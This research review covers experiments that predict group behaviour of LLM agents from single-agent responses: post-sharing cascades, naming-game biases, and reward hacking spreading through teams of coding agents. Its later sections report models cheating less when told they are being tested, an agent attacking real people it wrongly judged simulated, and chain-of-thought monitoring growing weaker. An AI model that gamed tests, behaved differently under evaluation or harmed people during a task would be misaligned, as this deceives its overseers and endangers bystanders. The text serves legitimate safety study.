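Researchers who run LLM agents themselves can hide one agent's posts from the others to see whether a theme still spreads, which nobody studying Moltbook from outside could do. They can also ask one agent the same question hundreds of times, including about situations that rarely occur in a log. Riedl's randomised prompts and the paired simulator runs changed the conditions for whole groups. Several experiments from 2026 instead change what a single agent reads, and some then use the replies to predict the group's behaviour.

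### Measuring one agent's response

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated the spread of a political post through networks of 1,000 agents. A random fraction of the agents, the seeds, share the post at the start. Any other agent with at least one sharing contact sees the post and decides whether to share it. Sharing is permanent, but an agent that declines decides again each time another of its contacts shares. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

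All the agents run on mistral:7b, a small open model. Baumann and Starnini prompted each agent to act as a user who wants to maximise engagement, showed it the post, and told it that $m$ of the $k$ peers it follows support the post. Nothing else varies, so an agent's decision can depend only on the post, $m$ and $k$. They estimated the probability of sharing, $f(m,k)$, by querying the model 200 times for each combination of $m$ and $k$. Because they set $m$ and $k$ themselves, homophily cannot distort the estimates as it would in a platform's logs.

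When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with probability at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. "Set the fraction of sharing contacts to 20%" is therefore as ambiguous as "set $S$ to 1" was in the vote with the biased coordinator. The number of sharing contacts doesn't determine the probability either. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had, but an agent with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18.

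The choice of post affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it with probability 0.82. For the other three posts, two about limiting or stopping migration and one about defunding the police, the probability was at most 0.23.

### From one agent to a thousand

An agent with several sharing contacts has had several chances to share. Its decisions are independent because it has no memory, so the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ of its contacts have is

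$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\big(1 - f(j,k)\big).$$

For example, an agent that shares with probability 0.1 at each of five exposures ends up sharing 41% of the time.

The next step uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the details of a network with averages. The main average is $q$, the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Given a value of $q$, the binomial formula gives the probability that an agent with $k$ contacts has none, one, two or more sharers among them, and $F$ gives the probability that the agent has shared in each case. Averaging over all agents, with more weight on well-connected ones because more links lead to them, gives a new value of $q$. Baumann and Starnini start from zero and repeat the calculation until $q$ stops changing. The final $q$ gives the fraction of agents that the cascade reaches, without any further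 queries.

A simpler network shows why some posts spread widely. Suppose every agent has exactly three contacts. An agent that shares a post after seeing it from one contact exposes the other two. If each of them shares the gun post with probability 0.82, every new sharer produces 1.64 more on average, and even a tiny seed can grow. For the other posts, the average is at most 0.46 and the cascade dies out. In the sparsest network that Baumann and Starnini studied, where agents have two contacts on average, each new sharer produces 0.79 more for the gun post and 0.03 to 0.33 for the rest. Because 0.79 is close enough to 1, a seed of about 1.6% of the agents reaches about 73% of the network.

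Baumann and Starnini tested these predictions against full simulations that queried a language model for every decision. They used two random networks, averaging two and five contacts per agent, and a network with hubs, in which most agents have three to five contacts but a few have far more, up to 155. The predictions were close to the simulated results for all four posts, including the seed fractions at which small cascades turned into large ones. The post about the police, and to a lesser extent the one about limiting migration, spread slightly earlier than predicted. Both sets of queries used the same prompt, so the gap presumably comes from sampling error in $f$ or an unnoticed difference in how the queries ran.

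This is one of the closest things yet to an end-to-end test of a causal abstraction for language model agents. The mean-field equations are the high-level model, the value mapping reduces 1,000 decisions to the fraction of agents that shared the post, and the interventions are choices of seed fraction, post and network. The design also makes success likely. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that they expected the agreement, since the prompt contains nothing that the measurement leaves out.

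### How much the fraction alone gets wrong

Threshold models of human behaviour often assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have done something. To test this fraction as a summary, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over all values of $k$ in the network, so that every agent with the same fraction of sharing contacts had the same probability of sharing. They also gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts, which imitates an experiment in one large group. The table shows the results for the network with hubs. The error is the average difference, over seed fractions from 0.5% to 30%, between the predicted final share of agents reached and the share predicted using both $m$ and $k$.

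| Post | Seed fraction needed to reach half the agents | Error of the plain average | Error of the weighted average | Error with the 155-contact response, matched by fraction | Error with the 155-contact response, matched by number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 0.061 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Stop migration | 0.133 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Defund the police | 0.099 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
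| Right to own a gun | 0.044 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The large-group response produces too much spread if agents respond to the fraction of their contacts who share, and too little if they respond to the number. In the first case, one sharer among three contacts counts as a third of the group, so every cascade spreads widely from even the smallest seed. In the second, an agent with three contacts can never see the dozen or so sharers it needs, so almost nothing spreads.

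The plain average is a rather weak baseline, though. It counts each value of $k$ once, so on this network 94% of the weight goes to the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts. The weighted average weights each value by how often a link leads to an agent with that many contacts. Across all four posts and three networks, weighting lowers the average error from 0.14 to 0.08, which may be tolerable for some purposes. And on the two random networks, the full simulations of the police post came closer to the plain average than to the detailed prediction.

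Still, an analyst who kept only the fraction could not easily tell how large the error was. The error is zero when every agent has the same number of contacts. When Baumann and Starnini rewired such a network step by step, keeping the average at seven contacts, the error of the plain average rose to between 0.17 and 0.30. They also looked for a correction factor that depends only on the network, but the error it would have to correct differed between posts by a factor of about two. Small mistakes in the response matter most near the tipping point. If each new sharer leads to 0.9 more on average, a small change grows tenfold, because $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$.

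### The price of the measurement

An agent with $k$ contacts can have from 1 to $k$ sharers among them, and each case takes 200 separate queries. For $k$ from 1 to 155, there are $155 \times 156 / 2 = 12{,}090$ combinations of contacts and sharers, which would take 2.4 million queries to cover. Baumann and Starnini covered 147 of these values of $k$ and report about two million queries per post.

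Simulating a cascade directly takes far fewer queries than measuring the response first. An agent decides at most once per contact, so a cascade among 1,000 agents with about six contacts each takes at most about 6,000 queries. The two million queries needed to measure the response would be enough for more than 300 such cascades. Measuring it is therefore worthwhile mainly for predicting cascades from many seeds on many networks. Most of the two million queries are needed because of the hubs. On the two random networks, no agent has more than 18 contacts, so 171 combinations and 34,200 queries would be enough, about as many queries as seven cascades on the denser network.

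The results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts, and nobody has checked whether rewording the gun post would change the unusual response to it. The networks are synthetic and contain few closed triangles of contacts, a condition the mean-field equations require to be accurate.

More complex agents would require more measurements. If an agent with 100 contacts responded differently to two kinds of contact, 50 of each, there would be 2,600 combinations to measure instead of 100. The formula for $F$ would also fail if an agent remembered its earlier refusals, because its decisions would no longer be independent. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such variables one at a time until the prediction matches the simulation. This would show how much detail an abstraction needs, but it requires simulating the full group for comparison.

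### Groups of different sizes

Memory is manageable if it is short and simple. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the prompt doesn't mention the size of the group.

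Each remembered encounter has four possible combinations of words, so there are $1 + 4 + 16 + \dots + 4^5 = 1{,}365$ possible memories. For each memory, Flint and colleagues read the probability of each word from the language model's output scores instead of sampling hundreds of answers. They stored these probabilities in a table and used it to simulate the group. Direct runs with language models agreed closely with the simulations. The table made it possible to study groups of 10,000 or more, but the results for large groups describe these simulations rather than live agents.

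They did this for GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, with eleven pairs of words. Groups nearly always settled on one word, and the group's preference could differ from that of an agent with no memories in three ways:

- It could be stronger. Agents that slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their initial preference would suggest.
- It could appear from nothing, as when agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
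- It could reverse, as when agents that initially favoured "straight" settled on "gay".

The reversals can occur because an agent's initial preference is its response to only one of the 1,365 memories, the empty one. Its responses to the other 1,364 can favour the opposite option, and only those responses matter after the first few encounters. The standard naming game, in which agents have fixed preferences, produces only the first effect.

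Group size changed the outcome even though each agent's table stayed the same. GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in about 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and essentially all groups of 1,000. A few chance matches can lead a small group to settle on either word, but chance averages out in a large group, so the bias in the agents' responses determines the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to roughly 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

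An abstraction fitted to groups of ten would predict "African" 72% of the time in groups of 1,000 and be wrong by 28 percentage points. For Llama with "straight" and "gay", the reversal occurs only in groups of six or more, so a model fitted to smaller groups would predict the wrong direction. More runs at the original size would not reveal either error. An analyst who has the table of responses can recompute the outcome for any group size rather than having to assume how the results from groups of ten scale.

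Size can also affect the agents' responses, as it did when Baumann and Starnini varied the number of contacts, and it can change the incentives. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had language models write strategies as computer programs, which then played cooperation games. In one game, each contribution doubles in value and all players share it equally. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. When simulated users copied the more successful strategies, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups, with poor results for everyone. Anyone who includes "number of agents" as a variable in a high-level model needs to state which of these things changes with it.

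### Planted cheats in teams of coding agents

The agents in both network studies chose between two short answers, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave its agents a realistic tool-using task. They had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests is wrong, so a correct program fails it. The instructions forbid agents to write code specially for a test and tell them to report a task that they can't complete as specified. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which here means making the faulty test pass anyway. The 17 preregistered experiments comprise 20,111 agent sessions and mostly used the model gpt-5.6-luna. A program detected possible cheats, and language models that didn't know the experimental condition then confirmed them.

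When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The 94% and 4% figures appear to come from live teams, where the teammates' own behaviour determined who saw a cheat. If so, the programming problem may be a common cause of the teammate's cheating and the agent's own, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too.

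Other experiments assigned the exposure. Vaid gave fresh agents a planted record containing zero, one, two or three accepted cheats. Neither the agent nor the problem can explain the differences below, because fresh sessions of one model are interchangeable and the analysis compares agents on the same problem. Each percentage comes from 78 agents.

| Accepted cheats in the planted record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
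|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One accepted cheat has a large effect on all three models. For gpt-5.6-luna, the effect is 52 percentage points, compared with 90 from the comparison in live teams. The experiments differ in other respects, but one would expect a gap in this direction if models are more likely to cheat on some problems than on others.

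Agents cheated at a high rate even without any cheat in the record. In the live teams, they cheated in 33% of cases in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

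The high-level variable "number of accepted cheats in view" leaves out details that affect whether agents cheat. Agents copied cheats that other agents had written in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats that the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84. A researcher who had used only the experimenters' cheats would have concluded that the behaviour hardly spreads. Similarly, an honest teammate's warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18, while a note in the shared record, in a separate experiment, made almost no difference.

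Changing only the label on a cheat helps to explain why agents copy it. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. But most agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated after an AI reviewer had assessed a teammate's cheat, although the reviewer had approved only one of those cheats. Agents probably also learn a method from a rejected cheat, because it still contains working code for passing the faulty test.

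Seeing a cheat accepted can make an agent more likely to cheat even when the record no longer contains it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. A model of how cheating spreads therefore has to include what remains in an agent's context, as well as what its teammates are doing now.

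### What the network comparison can show

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 live agents. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This comparison is not randomised. Vaid assigned the shape of each network and whether the honest agents posted warnings, but apart from the planted cheater, the live agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them, so an agent in a network without warnings was more likely both to cheat and to have a neighbour who did. This common cause can make neighbours appear to influence each other even when they don't.

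The programming problem matters even more. Each network worked on one of two problems, and none of the 3,055 agent sessions on the second involved cheating. If the 44% and the 2% pool both problems, part of the gap between them comes from differences between the problems. The thousands of sessions also provide little evidence about how cheating would spread on a third problem, because they come from only 12 networks and two problems.

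Some agents cheated without having seen a neighbour cheat. In the networks without warnings, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, although at most six of the 191 live agents in a network, or 3%, could have seen it. Some may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail it, compared with none of those with an empty record.

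The best evidence that a cheating neighbour has an effect comes from a planted record that resembles what an agent sees in the networks. The record contained six unlabelled submissions, one of them a cheat. Of the 80 agents who saw it, 61 cheated. The number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. So cheating spreads by exposure, at least on these problems, but the 44% and 2% don't measure how strongly. Response rates to planted records could serve as inputs to a mean-field calculation if researchers measured them separately for each problem and history.

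### From the test to the deployed agent

Single replies can predict a group's behaviour because an unchanged model responds to the same prompt in the same way in an experiment as on a live platform. But the prompts are rarely identical in practice, and capable models can respond to signs that they are being tested.

In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this effect by adding one line to a task that gave models an opportunity to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. It reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative, but it does intervene on what the model reads about its situation. The results suggest that a response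 measured on one version may not transfer to the next.

Models can also infer that they are in a test without being told. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model concluded from Mythos 5.2's internal activity that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected one of its choices. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, which is needed to predict what the model does outside a test.

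It is uncertain whether models behave better or worse when they suspect a test. Fable 5.2 behaved better, as one would expect. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about the test itself and that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so test results may rank models correctly while giving the wrong rates.

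Predicting a cascade requires accurate rates as well as a correct ranking. In the earlier network, where every agent has three contacts, suppose that in an experiment an agent shares with probability 0.45 after one contact has shared. Each new sharer then produces 0.9 more on average, and a small cascade dies out. If the probability in real use is 0.55, each produces 1.1 more and the cascade can grow. This 10-point difference is much smaller than the 27 points by which one line changed Fable 5.2's cheating.

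Claude Opus 5.5's low cheating rate in Vaid's experiments is hard to interpret. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, but it cheated about 30% of the time on peralice's benchmark. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may explain why it cheated less than the other models. It might also have recognised the faulty test as a trap. Repeating Vaid's experiment with and without a line about benchmarks would help separate these explanations.

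A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulated copies. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Asking an agent what it would do, or what it believes about its situation, therefore can't replace measuring what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

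Starting from real contexts can make measurements more realistic. OpenAI takes conversations from actual use, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another language model imitates the tools, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded tool calls. A researcher could use the same method to estimate how a team's reviewer responds to contexts from the team's own traces. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the imitated tool results can still reveal that the setting is artificial.

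Checking whether a measured response holds in real use requires observing deployed agents, which is becoming harder. Developers commonly use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models before their release and concludes that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. This is a particular problem for using written reasoning to check whether deployed agents act for the same reasons as the agents in an experiment. Comparing outcomes that a program can record, such as whether an agent shared a post or wrote code specially for a test, doesn't depend on that reasoning.
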